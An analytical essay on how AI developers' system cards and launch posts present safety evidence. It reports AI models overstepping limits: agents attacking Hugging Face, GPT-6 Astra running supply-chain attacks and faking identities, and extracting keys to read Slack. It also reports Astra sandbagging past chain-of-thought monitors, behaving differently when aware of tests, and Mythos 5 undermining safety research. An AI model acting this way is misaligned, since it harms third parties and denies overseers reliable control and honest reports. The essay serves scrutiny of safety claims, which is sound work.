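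METR expected Anthropic to correct the count in the public report and prepared a second version of its review on that assumption. The correction resolved METR's complaint about how Anthropic had presented the evidence, but METR still considered the evidence too weak.

Anthropic had a better defence in the card itself. It described the case for ruling out the threshold as "more tenuous than for any previous model" and admitted to being in "a gray zone". It had also promised a sabotage risk report that met the standard that would apply if Opus 4.6 had crossed the threshold, so that compliance wouldn't depend on such a subjective judgement. It published that report on 10 February, about five days after the card. The survey therefore matters much less in practice, though anyone who saw only "0 of 16" would have thought the evidence much stronger than it was.

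### Were ChatGPT's mental-health risks "mitigated"?

The same question about evidence arose over ChatGPT, which hundreds of millions of people were already using. On 14 October 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that the company had "mitigated" ChatGPT's mental-health problems and would allow erotic content for verified adults. Steven Adler, who had worked at OpenAI for four years and led safety projects there, objected in the New York Times. He wrote that Altman had provided little evidence that the risks were gone, and that if OpenAI was confident it should "prove it". DT Next's *Moral hazard* reprints part of the article.

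Adler had analysed the full chat record in one such case, that of Allan Brooks, a ChatGPT user with no history of mental illness who spiralled into paranoia for about three weeks, Fortune (2025) reported. The New York Times found nearly 50 people who had had mental-health crises while talking to ChatGPT; nine went to hospital and three died, according to an extract in Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*. Cases like these show that the harm was serious, but not how common it was or whether it had become rarer.

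OpenAI published its figures on 27 October, the day before Adler's article appeared. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) covers three kinds of risk and measures improvement in three ways:

| | Psychosis and mania | Suicide and self-harm | Emotional reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users showing possible signs in a given week | 0.07% | 0.15% | 0.15% |
| Fall in undesired responses, real use | 65% | 65% | about 80% |
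| Fall in undesired responses compared with GPT-4o, rated by clinicians | 39% | 52% | 42% |
| Acceptable responses on a hard automated test, August and October versions of GPT-5 | 27%, then 92% | 77%, then 91% | 50%, then 97% |

Irina Raicu, who directs an internet ethics program at the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics, considered these small percentages alongside Altman's recent figure of 800 million weekly users. That figure would mean that about 560,000 people a week showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 1.2 million had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. OpenAI warned that such conversations are so rare that small differences in method can change the estimates a lot.

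OpenAI opened its post by saying it had worked with more than 170 mental-health experts and reduced undesired responses by 65–80%. That range was OpenAI's estimate from real conversations, though many readers would infer that the experts had measured it. When clinicians rated responses themselves, they found reductions of 39–52% relative to an older model, GPT-4o. OpenAI disclosed both sets of figures but led with the larger ones. The clinicians agreed with one another only 71–77% of the time, so their ratings are also imperfect.

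Like OpenAI's 82% claim about GPT-4, the 65% figure has no baseline, so it doesn't show how often bad responses still occur. The automated tests do give absolute scores, but OpenAI wrote in its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) that it had built them around cases its existing models handled badly. Although this is a sensible way to find problems, it probably exaggerates the new model's improvement, because the tests focus on the old model's weaknesses and may miss new ones.

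OpenAI provided evidence of improvement, with more detail and caveats than Altman's announcement. Many people would take "mitigated" to mean that the problem was over, and OpenAI didn't provide evidence of that. It also didn't publish earlier estimates of how many users were in distress, so outsiders couldn't see whether that number was falling.

OpenAI promised to include emotional reliance and mental-health emergencies other than suicide in its standard tests of future models, and acknowledged that there was more to do. In a later post, it described work on recognising dangers that become clear only over a conversation, but said the work covered self-harm and harm to others, not delusions or emotional reliance.

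### Which complaints have later cards met?

Anthropic has become more open about tests that no longer work. Stein-Perlman complained that the company had called a biology test saturated for Sonnet 3.7, then used it for Claude 4 without mentioning this. In the Opus 4.6 card, Anthropic acknowledged that its automated biology tests for the next safety level were largely saturated and couldn't help rule that level out. It explained what it was relying on instead, including a trial in which people with the model did about twice as well as those without it, but produced no plan that experts broadly considered likely to succeed. Anthropic still described its account of the dangers at that level as preliminary, so the card doesn't settle what result would count as dangerous.

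According to the card, Anthropic also tried harder to elicit the model's capabilities. It tested versions without safety training, which are less likely to refuse, and considered the best score any version achieved. This also guards against relying on a weaker checkpoint, as OpenAI had with o1.

Anthropic also answered part of nostalgebraist's objection. It had another model look for sandbagging in 1,000 test records, and staff checked the suspicious ones. They found no explicit cases, though Anthropic admitted that they could easily have missed subtle, unspoken sandbagging. In a more informative experiment, researchers suppressed the tested model's internal signs of recognising a test. Some misbehaviour, mainly cooperation with harmful instructions, rose modestly, which suggests that a little of the model's good behaviour in tests may depend on noticing that it is being tested.

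Outside testing has improved less. Britain's AI Security Institute had three working days with an early version of Opus 4.6, and Apollo Research didn't have enough time to reach a formal assessment, according to Mowshowitz. METR had much better access for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let it examine their most capable internal models and those models' unedited reasoning. But when Anthropic published its next risk report in August, the trust that oversees the company had not used its power to request an outside review, as Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Anthropic Risk Report*.

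Judging the risk from automated research has become even harder. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security writer's summary, says that Anthropic still rated that risk "low" in August, but with noticeably less conviction because its best task-based tests had saturated.

As models pass more of these tests, developers find it harder to argue that a model lacks a dangerous ability. Stein-Perlman observed in an August 2025 follow-up that companies had started to cite safeguards instead. That argument needs different evidence, because testing how well a filter recognises dangerous questions does not show whether the filter is switched on in practice. Anthropic disclosed in its August 2026 risk report that for eleven months its filters against bioweapons help had not run on the platforms where contractors rate its models' answers. About 50,000 people had access and generated some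 133 million exchanges, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

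## Was GPT-6 Astra shown to be OpenAI's most aligned model?

Filters can miss things, and developers sometimes leave them off, so developers also try to build models that behave well without them. An aligned model does what its developer and users intend, even where nobody has written a rule. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, it introduced the model in its launch post as "the world's most intelligent and aligned model", and further down called it "our most aligned model".

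OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published the same day, claims only that Astra is better aligned than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had to compare just two models to show this. It would also have to test its older models to show that Astra was its most aligned model, and its competitors' models to show that Astra was the most aligned in the world.

### A test of staying in scope

OpenAI's main evidence came from a test it built after its agents broke out of an internal hacking test in July and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. OpenAI wanted to know whether a model stuck on a hard problem would again target something outside its task.

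For the new test, OpenAI took some of the hardest problems from ExploitGym, an academic set of capture-the-flag hacking challenges. It planted a second flag, a piece of hidden text, in the software surrounding the test, where the model was not supposed to look. Reaching this flag took about as much work as solving one of the easier ExploitGym problems. OpenAI thought a well-aligned model should know to leave this trap, or honeypot, alone, however often it had failed at its real task.

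According to the launch post, Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time and Astra 0%. In the system card, OpenAI reported a rate of 55.4% for Sol at maximum reasoning effort, and a rerun on a slightly updated test later in September gave 59.6%. The launch post's figure for Sol may be lower because its tables use each model's best result at any effort. Astra's rate was zero each time. It solved the assigned problem legitimately in 1.3% of cases, so it wasn't simply refusing to take part.

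These rates come from models tested without their usual safeguards, on problems chosen to provoke attacks, so they don't measure how often Sol attacks something in everyday work. Astra's rate of zero also doesn't show that it always stays in scope. OpenAI acknowledged this in a 9 September update to the card, noting that the test covers only two planted services and provides limited evidence about other tasks.

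### Two pairs of figures for computer use

OpenAI also tested whether Astra could use a computer without causing harm that nobody asked for, such as leaking data or buying something without permission. The tasks put the model in ordinary workplace software, with ambiguous instructions and confusing permissions, though there was always a safe way to finish. OpenAI published several results:

| Setup | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Sol's rate relative to Astra's |
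|---|---|---|---|
| Launch post, simple research setup | 22.0% | 2.4% | 9.2 times |
| System card, no confirmation policy | 18.8% | 3.4% | 5.5 times |
| System card, with confirmation policy | 8.0% | 3.0% | 2.7 times |
| Launch post, with Auto-review | 4.3% | 1.8% | 2.4 times |

The first two rows appear to be separate measurements rather than an original figure and a correction. OpenAI explained in a footnote to the launch post that it uses a simpler setup when it compares its models with other companies', and that the more complex configuration in Codex can produce different error rates. The system card's change log lists no revision of the 18.8% and 3.4% figures.

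The last two rows are closer to what customers get. The confirmation policy specifies when the model should stop and ask the user, and Auto-review has a second model check risky commands. With either protection, Sol improves a lot and Astra only a little, so Astra's advantage shrinks from about ninefold to less than threefold. Astra is still better, but someone who saw only the 22.0% and 2.4% figures would expect a bigger change in practice.

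The simple setup is also the basis for OpenAI's claim that Astra is the world's most aligned model. OpenAI designed the test and compared Astra with three Anthropic models on it. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 9.5%, Claude Opus 5 scored 11.5% and Claude Fable 5 scored 18.3%. No other row in the launch post's alignment table has a score for another company's model, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash has a column but no alignment scores.

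### Fewer problems in ordinary work

OpenAI's broadest evidence came from replaying 54,218 tasks that its staff had given to Codex. OpenAI kept each conversation unchanged up to the last turn, then had Astra and Sol each complete that turn, with software simulating their tools' responses. A monitor rated any misbehaviour from 0 to 4. Level 3 covers behaviour that a reasonable user wouldn't expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting stored data without asking.

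Sol received 73 flags at level 3 and Astra 34, and neither reached level 4. Both numbers are a tiny share of all tasks, but the difference is too large to be due to chance. Milder problems also became less common, falling from 19.46% of tasks with Sol to 13.62% with Astra, but Astra searched for passwords and other credentials more often. In one of Astra's level 3 cases, a user asked it to look into duplicate notifications, and it extracted a secret key from a running service and used the key to read Slack messages.

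In another test, each model ran into a warning or an access restriction during a low-stakes task. Sol looked for a way around it 64% of the time, and Astra did so 19% of the time.

### A model that is harder to monitor

In the same card, OpenAI reported that Astra showed "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability compared to previous models". Models like Astra write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and developers use other software to check this reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. Monitorability is how well this checking works.

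Astra tends to write less than Sol and to leave out the evidence that a monitor needs. It can also do more without written reasoning. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated that without it, Astra could solve maths problems that take a person about 31 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for Sol.

Astra also has more control over what it writes in its reasoning. OpenAI gave models arbitrary rules to follow there, such as using only lowercase letters. In reasoning of 750 to 1,250 tokens (words or pieces of words), Astra obeyed 60.9% of the time, Sol 16.1% and the older GPT-5.5 1.7%. Obeying such a rule is harmless in itself, but a model that can control its reasoning this way could also keep something out of it.

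OpenAI tested this directly with sandbagging. It told both models to underperform on questions about dangerous knowledge and to avoid detection. A monitor reading only the reasoning caught nearly all of Sol's sandbagging but less than 11% of Astra's. OpenAI concluded that if Astra tried to sandbag covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably". (Transformer quoted this sentence without the word "reliably", and OpenAI's change log records no edit to it, so either OpenAI added the word without saying so or the quotation dropped it.)

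These results show what Astra can do when told to, not what it does by itself. Monitors with access to a model's actions as well as its reasoning also did much better in some tests. When OpenAI instructed Astra to attack the honeypot, they caught every attack. Sandbagging is harder to detect from a model's actions, because a deliberately wrong answer looks the same as an honest mistake.

OpenAI disclosed the decline in monitorability in all three documents, but the launch post understates it. In the post, OpenAI described the finding as "based on tests that explicitly asked it to evade monitoring". In the card, it also reported lower monitorability in its standard tests, in which nobody asked Astra to hide anything. A reader of the launch post would think the problem arises only when someone asks Astra to evade monitoring.

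### Why good behaviour in tests became weaker evidence

A model might score 0% on the honeypot because it respects limits, or because it suspects a test and expects to be caught. Researchers have mostly relied on a model's written reasoning to tell these cases apart, but Astra's has become less informative.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 100 runs look good only because the model detects that it is being watched. Clean-looking reasoning is fairly reassuring if a monitor catches this in 90 of those runs, but it is very weak evidence if the monitor catches only 10. The test score would be the same in both cases.

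Astra also mentions more often than Sol that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. In the Codex replay, it did so in 9.6% of tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol. Apollo Research, which tested Astra for three days before its release, found signs of evaluation awareness in 50.6% of samples at maximum effort. Astra falsified data in 17 of Apollo's 10,000 runs, while Sol did so in 36 of 100. But Apollo thought low rates like Astra's "do not provide substantial evidence about the model's alignment or misalignment", because of the evaluation awareness and the short testing period.

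This was Transformer's main criticism of OpenAI. It called the company irresponsible for making the claim while knowing that its most important evidence was doubtful. It also quoted two worried OpenAI employees. Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher, said that monitorability had "no good substitute now". Marcus Williams, who works on monitoring, was very worried that Astra was already sandbagging on safety-related tasks it didn't like. Williams is well placed to suspect this, but OpenAI hasn't published evidence that would confirm it.

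Ryan Greenblatt, who had helped investigate the Hugging Face incident, wasn't encouraged that particular kinds of misbehaviour had dropped from a high rate to almost zero. To him, this suggested that OpenAI was covering up specific problems and leaving the underlying drives in place. Other critics pointed out that Astra's scores were perfect in the most artificial tests, while serious flags in the more realistic Codex replay had only halved. You would expect this pattern if Astra had learned to avoid a few recognisable traps, but also if it had become better behaved in general, since a planted trap is clearly off limits and a real task often leaves it unclear what the user would allow.

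Some critics went further and argued that a fall to zero was more worrying than a smaller improvement. Earlier models misbehaved even when they were certain to be caught, which let researchers see the problem. In the critics' view, a model that stops misbehaving only where it would be caught is more dangerous. The worry is reasonable, but a well-aligned model would also score zero, so the score alone can't be evidence of danger.

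Evaluation awareness doesn't fully explain the honeypot result either. Sol's reasoning also covered how the test might work, including how the honeypot was built, yet Sol still attacked it more than half the time. So the two models differ in more than whether they notice the test. OpenAI may have taught Astra to respect limits or only to be more careful about getting caught, and the honeypot test can't show which.

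### OpenAI's answer

OpenAI responded to some of this in the 9 September update, writing that it had not built training exercises to target the honeypot test or reproduce the Hugging Face incident. Its training penalises cheating and unauthorised actions in other tasks, and the honeypot test checks whether the effect of that training carries over. OpenAI designed some of its other tests, including the one with warnings, after Astra's training was complete.

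This is a good answer to the charge that OpenAI trained Astra for the test, but a weaker one to the worry that Astra avoids cheating only when it might get caught. Training can penalise only detected cheating, so a model could learn either not to cheat at all or to cheat only when no one is likely to notice.

OpenAI also wrote that Astra's better results on alignment tests made it confident in releasing the model, even though it found Astra harder to monitor. It wrote that there is "no substitute" for the model's underlying alignment, which it sees as "the main lever" for avoiding harm, with monitoring as an additional layer of protection. It added monitoring to all public use in which Astra operates software tools.

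This argument has some merit, because a monitor can miss things or react too late, so it is better to have a model that doesn't need stopping. But OpenAI partly depends on monitoring to know whether the model is aligned. In the Codex replay, for example, OpenAI judged misbehaviour by reading the models' reasoning, so flags could have fallen partly because the monitor no longer detects some misbehaviour. This probably doesn't explain most of the fall, since many level 3 acts, such as disabling a monitoring system, are visible in the model's actions. The honeypot test avoids this problem because it measures whether the model attacked.

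OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, promised at the launch event that the company would "withhold scaling" if its ability to monitor alignment fell below a certain level. Transformer objected that nobody outside OpenAI knew what that level was, or why Astra hadn't already reached it.

### The British test that pointed the other way

On 28 September, AISI published a test in which Astra did worse than Sol. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), a pre-release version of Astra completed a supply-chain attack (inserting harmful code into software that other people rely on) on targets outside its assignment in 29.2% of runs. Sol did so in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none. Astra also created fake identities to deceive the developers of an open-source project.

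AISI ran the test in a simulation, using other AI models to imitate the tools and the internet. Astra had to solve a difficult hacking challenge that earlier attempts had failed to solve, and internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. AISI had a similar incident over the summer, with real internet access. According to OpenAI, AISI hadn't explicitly told the agents in that incident how they could use the internet, and Sol took two unsanctioned actions while looking for a way in.

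OpenAI had already reported in the system card that Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 of AISI's runs, or 12%, when the instructions didn't mention whether the internet was in scope. When AISI ruled out the internet more explicitly, Astra attacked outside targets in 2 of 500 runs. Help Net Security's headline, that Astra attacked "despite being told not to", is therefore true of only a handful of runs. The 12% and the 29.2% probably come from different sets of runs, though Help Net Security doesn't compare them.

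Both OpenAI and AISI had switched off the safeguards against hacking, so these don't explain why Astra did better than Sol in one test and worse in the other. Several other differences might:

- OpenAI's honeypot was part of the test's own machinery, much like the systems that OpenAI's agents had attacked in July. AISI's targets were other people's software projects, a different kind of temptation.
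- AISI's 29.2% counts completed attacks, which take skill, while OpenAI counted serious attempts. A less capable model might try just as often and fail. This can't be the whole explanation, because AISI also found more unsanctioned attack activity in general from Astra.
- Astra often noticed that AISI's environment might be simulated. If it attacked only because it had correctly worked out that nothing was real, the result says much less about how it would act in the real world.

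AISI treated simulation awareness as its main limitation, but still thought it "possible the model could attempt this unsanctioned behaviour" outside a simulation, partly because models from other companies had mistaken real systems for simulations and then attacked them.

Critics of OpenAI should apply the same caution to both tests. If Astra's awareness of being tested makes its good behaviour in OpenAI's honeypot test hard to interpret, it also makes its bad behaviour in AISI's test hard to interpret. But the two results don't cancel out, because a model that never misbehaved in the honeypot test can still misbehave elsewhere, and AISI found at least one kind of situation in which Astra often does.

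Even there, Astra improved on its predecessors by often asking for permission before attacking, which Sol and GPT-5.5 never did. It received an automated reply to use its best judgement and sometimes took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. In a separate test, AISI found no instances of Astra sabotaging AI safety research.

### What "most aligned" could fairly mean

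OpenAI could fairly have written that Astra broke rules less often than Sol in nearly all of the company's own tests, and less often than three Claude models in one of those tests. This is useful to someone who wants a model to fill in forms or fix code, and is probably a good guide to how Astra will behave for them.

The claim that Astra is OpenAI's most aligned model goes further than the evidence. Most of the card's alignment results compare Astra only with Sol, which set a low bar, or with Sol and its smaller versions. OpenAI reported hardly any alignment results for GPT-5.5, which never completed an attack in AISI's test, perhaps because it lacked the skill. On 22 September OpenAI added two new models to the card, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. In a test that tempted models to contact other agents through a message board, Astra tried to communicate in 27% of the samples in which it found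 the board, while Luna never did. GPT-6 Sol was also much less able than Astra to control its written reasoning. The ranking therefore depends heavily on the test chosen, though neither result shows that the newer models are better aligned overall.

The claim that Astra is "the world's most aligned model" has the least support, because OpenAI tested so few competitors. TheLABEL also suggests that alignment is a single measured quantity, but OpenAI measured behaviour in particular tests. It warned in the same card that the absence of failures in those tests doesn't establish that Astra will respect every restriction elsewhere. Neither the launch post nor the safety overview mentions evaluation awareness, so people who read only those would miss one of the main reasons to doubt the result.

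The individual test results may all be accurate, but the headline overstates what they show. The safety overview's claim that the model is "better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol" is much closer to the evidence, although AISI's test is a serious exception even to that claim.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September, the day AISI published its test, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI was shelving the planned October public release of its next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. According to Reuters' account of that report, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* linked the decision to concern that existing safeguards might not be enough for future models.

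GPT-6.1 was a different model, so its failure doesn't show that GPT-6 Astra was misaligned. OpenAI deserves credit for finding the problem in its own tests and holding the model back. But GPT-6.1 failed at staying in scope, on which GPT-6 Astra had scored perfectly a few weeks earlier, so OpenAI had evidently not found a way to carry that behaviour over reliably to the next version. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that OpenAI has since released another successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

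## Can a system card mislead about something it discloses?

OpenAI disclosed Astra's loss of monitorability in its launch post but played it down. In June 2026, Anthropic's launch post for Claude Fable 5 did not mention a safeguard that would make the model less useful for certain work without telling the user. The 319-page system card described the safeguard accurately and explicitly, so the dispute that followed was partly about whether it is enough to disclose a fact somewhere.

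### A fourth safeguard

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June alongside Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer restrictions, which only a few trusted partners could use. In the launch post, Anthropic said that software filters, called classifiers, would check requests to Fable in three areas: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (training another model on Claude's answers). Flagged requests would go to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and Anthropic wrote that "Users will be informed whenever this occurs".

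Section 1.5 of the system card added a fourth area, requests "targeting frontier LLM development", such as building the systems that train large language models or designing chips for them. Anthropic wrote that it would limit Fable's effectiveness on these requests, which Fable would still answer itself, and that the safeguard would "not be visible to the user". *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* (2026), an essay published the day after the system card, reproduces the passage.

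Anthropic said it could do this by changing the user's prompt, adjusting the model's internal activity while it worked (using steering vectors), or retraining a small part of the model to do worse.

Anthropic also said it imposed the restriction because it worried about speeding up other developers, who might build equally risky systems without equally good safeguards. Its terms of service already banned customers from using Claude to develop competing models, but a technical barrier would also affect companies that ignored the ban. The passage didn't explain why the barrier had to be hidden.

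Anthropic estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. The share could be much higher within those organisations. If they sent 0.1% of all requests, including all the affected ones, the safeguard would affect 30% of their requests to Fable. The share would be lower if they were unusually heavy users.

### Outcry and reversal

Someone quoted the passage on the forum Hacker News less than an hour after the link to Anthropic's card went up. A blogger, Jonathon Ready, wrote about it under the title "If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know", and the software developer Simon Willison shared Ready's post with his readers on 10 June. Willison (2026) quotes the passage at length.

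According to Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work*, Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI policy, called it "shockingly hostile" to degrade machine-learning research without telling the user. He also thought the policy greatly strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety as an excuse for monopoly. Nathan Lambert, who works on openly available models, found it "appalling" to lose access to the best models "in an under the table fashion". Goldman (2026) collected these reactions in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* and noted that some of the critics were safety experts who usually side with Anthropic.

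Some of the objections would apply just as much to a restriction that users could see. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI complained that Anthropic would go on using its best model for frontier research while hindering everyone else, which would increase the imbalance of power. Behnam Neyshabur, who had co-led Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, feared that medical researchers would lose help with the AI part of their projects.

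Anthropic kept the safeguard, but a spokesperson told Goldman that the company would make it visible. "We made the wrong tradeoff, and we apologize for not getting the balance right," the spokesperson said. Anthropic published a revised card on 11 June, two days after the launch. The company's apps now sent requests about frontier development to Opus 4.8 and notified the user, as they did in the other three areas. By default, developers who connected their own software to Fable would get a refusal with a reason, but they could choose to have Opus answer instead.

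Anthropic warned that the visible version might flag more innocent requests while it refined the filters. A commenter under *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* had already been switched to Opus while checking possibly incorrect maths in a published machine-learning paper. The commenter said the work was high quality and that they wouldn't have known about the switch without the notice. This suggests that a false alarm may do little harm, but also that users would rarely notice a hidden one.

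### Did the safeguard deceive users?

Critics objected both to the safeguard and to where Anthropic had disclosed it. The first objection doesn't depend on where the disclosure appeared. Anthropic had disclosed that it would sometimes weaken Fable's answers, but not when, so even a customer who had read Section 1.5 carefully could not tell whether a particular answer had been weakened.

mkotlikov, in *Fable 5 Considered Harmful*, explains why this matters most to people the filter flags by mistake. Someone who gets a refusal knows about it and can look for help elsewhere. Someone who gets a deliberately poor answer will probably blame the difficulty of the problem, their data or their own prompt. They also pay the full price for it, which for Fable 5 was $50 per million tokens of output.

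The 0.03% estimate wasn't very reassuring either, because it measured how often the safeguard would act, not how often it would act correctly. If only 0.01% of traffic came from frontier development, the safeguard would be wrong about at least two-thirds of the requests it affected. As mkotlikov points out, nobody outside Anthropic could check the estimate.

A hidden safeguard would also have made it harder to test the model independently. According to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, recorded switches to Opus caused by the visible filters in a separate log. Testers had to search the logs to separate the two models' answers, but they could do it. Anthropic could also report that 20.9% of Fable's attempts at Terminal-Bench, a coding test, had triggered a safety refusal and a switch to Opus, and that Fable scored 84.3% to Mythos 5's 88%. With the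 hidden safeguard, outsiders would have seen a lower score and been unable to explain it.

*Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* offers a reasonable argument for secrecy, which Anthropic didn't make in the passage. People who want to get round a filter often use software that tries many versions of a request and learns from each refusal. Britain's AISI had recently published a method of this kind that worked against Anthropic's filters. If the only sign of failure is a slightly worse answer, the software has much less to learn from. But the piece also asks why Anthropic didn't hide its filters for hacking and biology, where getting round them seems more dangerous, and the argument doesn't easily explain this.

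The essay also raised concerns about safety research, much of which is close to frontier development. Its writer had talked to many friends who did such research. Almost none of them could tell whether the safeguard would affect them, and they were reluctant to use Fable at all. The safeguard made the developer's own model do something similar to sandbagging, which some safety researchers study.

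Anthropic seems to have noticed a connection between the hidden safeguard and the risk that a misaligned Claude might undermine research at other AI developers. The section of its system card that assesses this risk originally had a footnote about the alignment of models that had the safeguard. Anthropic removed the footnote on 11 June as no longer relevant.

So the critics were largely right about the safeguard, and Anthropic's apology more or less conceded this.

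### Was the disclosure buried?

The second complaint, that the passage was "buried" in the card, is weaker than it sounds. Goldman and a follow-up article in Fortune (2026) both used that word, but Section 1.5 is in the introduction, under the heading "Novel safeguards", and starts on page 13 of the revised edition. The original wording also bluntly contrasted the hidden safeguard with the three visible ones.

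Anthropic could also say that critics knew about the safeguard only because the company had disclosed it. Affected users would have seen only weaker answers, so outsiders might have taken months to discover the safeguard, or might never have discovered it. If a company is criticized more for disclosing an awkward fact than for omitting it, other companies may omit theirs.

This is a good defence of the card, but not of the launch post, which far more people were likely to read. In the post, Anthropic introduced its list with "The following are the areas covered by the classifiers", left out the fourth area, and promised that users would be told. Each statement may have been literally true, because the promise covered only the three listed areas and Anthropic called the fourth safeguard a set of "interventions" in the card, not a classifier. But an ordinary reader would conclude that users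 would always be told when Fable was holding back. That was false, and Anthropic could have prevented the misunderstanding with one more sentence in the post. *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* called the omission "quite misleading", which seems fair.

The card's executive summary doesn't mention the fourth safeguard either. It says that Fable has safeguards for "high-risk domains such as biology and cybersecurity", and the changelog records no edit to that sentence. The passage describing the fourth safeguard comes ten pages later, so a reader who stopped after the summary would have missed it.

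The passage reached the public quickly only because so many experts were reading the card on the day of a major launch. A similar passage in the card for a minor update might go unnoticed for much longer.

The revised card is less informative than the original in one respect. The changelog says Anthropic has "updated the behavior" of the safeguards and revised their descriptions, and links to its X post about the change. Section 7.6, on model welfare, says that the first version involved "runtime modification of Claude's capabilities" and that early prototypes caused repeated reasoning failures. Neither passage mentions that Anthropic had planned to hide the safeguard from users, which was the subject of the dispute. Anthropic also removed the 0.03% estimate from Section 1.5, which now says only that the filters "should not impact the vast majority of AI development or research".

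### Simula compares the cards

In its analysis of the card, Simula's Centre for AI Security and Safety also criticised the hidden safeguard, but its more serious complaint was about worsening safety results presented under a reassuring headline.

The reviewers, led by Michael Riegler, had four earlier Anthropic cards and competitors' cards for comparison. They assessed the documents rather than the models. When Simula published its summary, nobody outside Anthropic could have tested the models, because a US export-control order had led Anthropic to shut both down for every user.

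Developers have little incentive to point out regressions, meaning results worse than those of earlier models, so comparing successive cards is a good way to find them. This works only if the tests stay the same, and they changed between Google's two editions of the Gemini 2.5 Pro card.

Simula's most striking finding came from AISI tests that Anthropic reported in the card, in which Mythos 5 was about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research tasks. Simula explains that compromising these tasks means actively working against attempts to test and evaluate the model's own behaviour.

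A sevenfold rise in such behaviour is worrying, but Simula's summary doesn't give the rates, so readers can't tell whether the behaviour is common or rare. They can't tell this from OpenAI's 82% claim about GPT-4 either.

Anthropic's headline claim was more reassuring. In the launch post, it wrote that misaligned behaviour in its own automated tests was "low, and similar to that of Opus 4.8". In the card's executive summary, it ranked Mythos 5 roughly level with Opus 4.8, slightly behind an earlier model called Mythos Preview, and ahead of all its other models. The summary doesn't mention AISI's finding, and the section on AISI's tests begins on page 129.

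A system card can mislead even when its headline and its findings are both accurate, because an average over many situations can easily hide a large change in one kind of behaviour. In Anthropic's automated tests, another AI model probed Mythos 5 in about 1,450 scenarios, and a third model scored its behaviour from 1 to 10. Only 86 of the scenarios started from real work sessions that Anthropic had picked as good opportunities to subvert the company and its safety work. If Mythos 5 had scored two points worse in all 86, its average across all the scenarios would have risen by only about 0.12. The average is still useful for comparing models in general.

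The card also reports that Mythos 5 refused to help with legitimate safety research less often than any other model Anthropic had tested. If AISI's finding is right, the model agrees to help more readily but is more likely to undermine the work. A summary for readers who care about safety research should have mentioned both results.

### Were the other regressions hidden?

Simula's complaint is less convincing for two other regressions it mentions. One is that Mythos 5 handled the risk of self-harm less well than earlier models. But Anthropic disclosed "some regressions" in responses to discussions of suicide and self-harm in the executive summary. The disclosure came after a more comforting sentence about the model performing similarly to previous ones, but anyone who read the paragraph would have seen it.

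That paragraph is vaguer about the remedy. Anthropic wrote that it had "largely dealt with" the problem by updating the system prompt (the standing instructions given to the model) on claude.ai, its own chat service. Companies that build chatbots on Fable 5 write their own system prompts, so their users wouldn't automatically benefit. Anthropic said it was also working on the problem in the training of future models.

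The other regression concerns prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides instructions in material the model reads, such as a web page. Simula says that Mythos 5 and its safeguards had become less effective at blocking these attacks. According to the executive summary, the results were mixed. Mythos 5 came between Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview on coding and computer-use tests. On an outside benchmark from the security company Gray Swan, it had the best result Anthropic had yet seen, which Simula's summary doesn't mention.

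The reasoning that Mythos 5 writes out before it answers is a better example for Simula's case. In the executive summary, Anthropic described it as "somewhat denser and more difficult to interpret" than that of earlier models, with more jargon. But around page 107 it printed a sample from near the end of training in which the model's reasoning about a card puzzle has turned into strings of symbols, fragments of words and screaming. Anthropic wrote that the reasoning became incomprehensible in most long attempts at that puzzle. It chose the sample as an extreme case, but its broader tests also found illegible reasoning "clearly elevated" compared with three earlier models. "Somewhat denser" is a mild description of this for someone who reads only the summary, especially since developers rely on written reasoning to catch misbehaviour.

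At least once, though, Anthropic made the summary sound worse than the rest of the card. For 16 days, the executive summary rated the risk from misaligned behaviour as "low", while the detailed section rated it "very low". Anthropic corrected the summary to "very low" on 25 June. The mismatch was probably a slip, and it is hard to reconcile with a deliberate effort to make every headline reassuring.

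Simula also reported comparable regressions in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5 and called this a pattern across the leading developers. The pattern makes the regressions more important, because customers can't avoid them by switching to another company, but it doesn't excuse leaving AISI's finding out of the summary. Anthropic doesn't seem to have replied publicly to the analysis.

### Which test answers had the model already seen?

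Simula also wrote that Anthropic had stopped disclosing certain details about contamination, which occurs when a model's training data includes a test's questions or answers. Developers can't always prevent this, because popular tests and their solutions spread across the internet, but they can look for signs of memorisation and report how much it affects scores.

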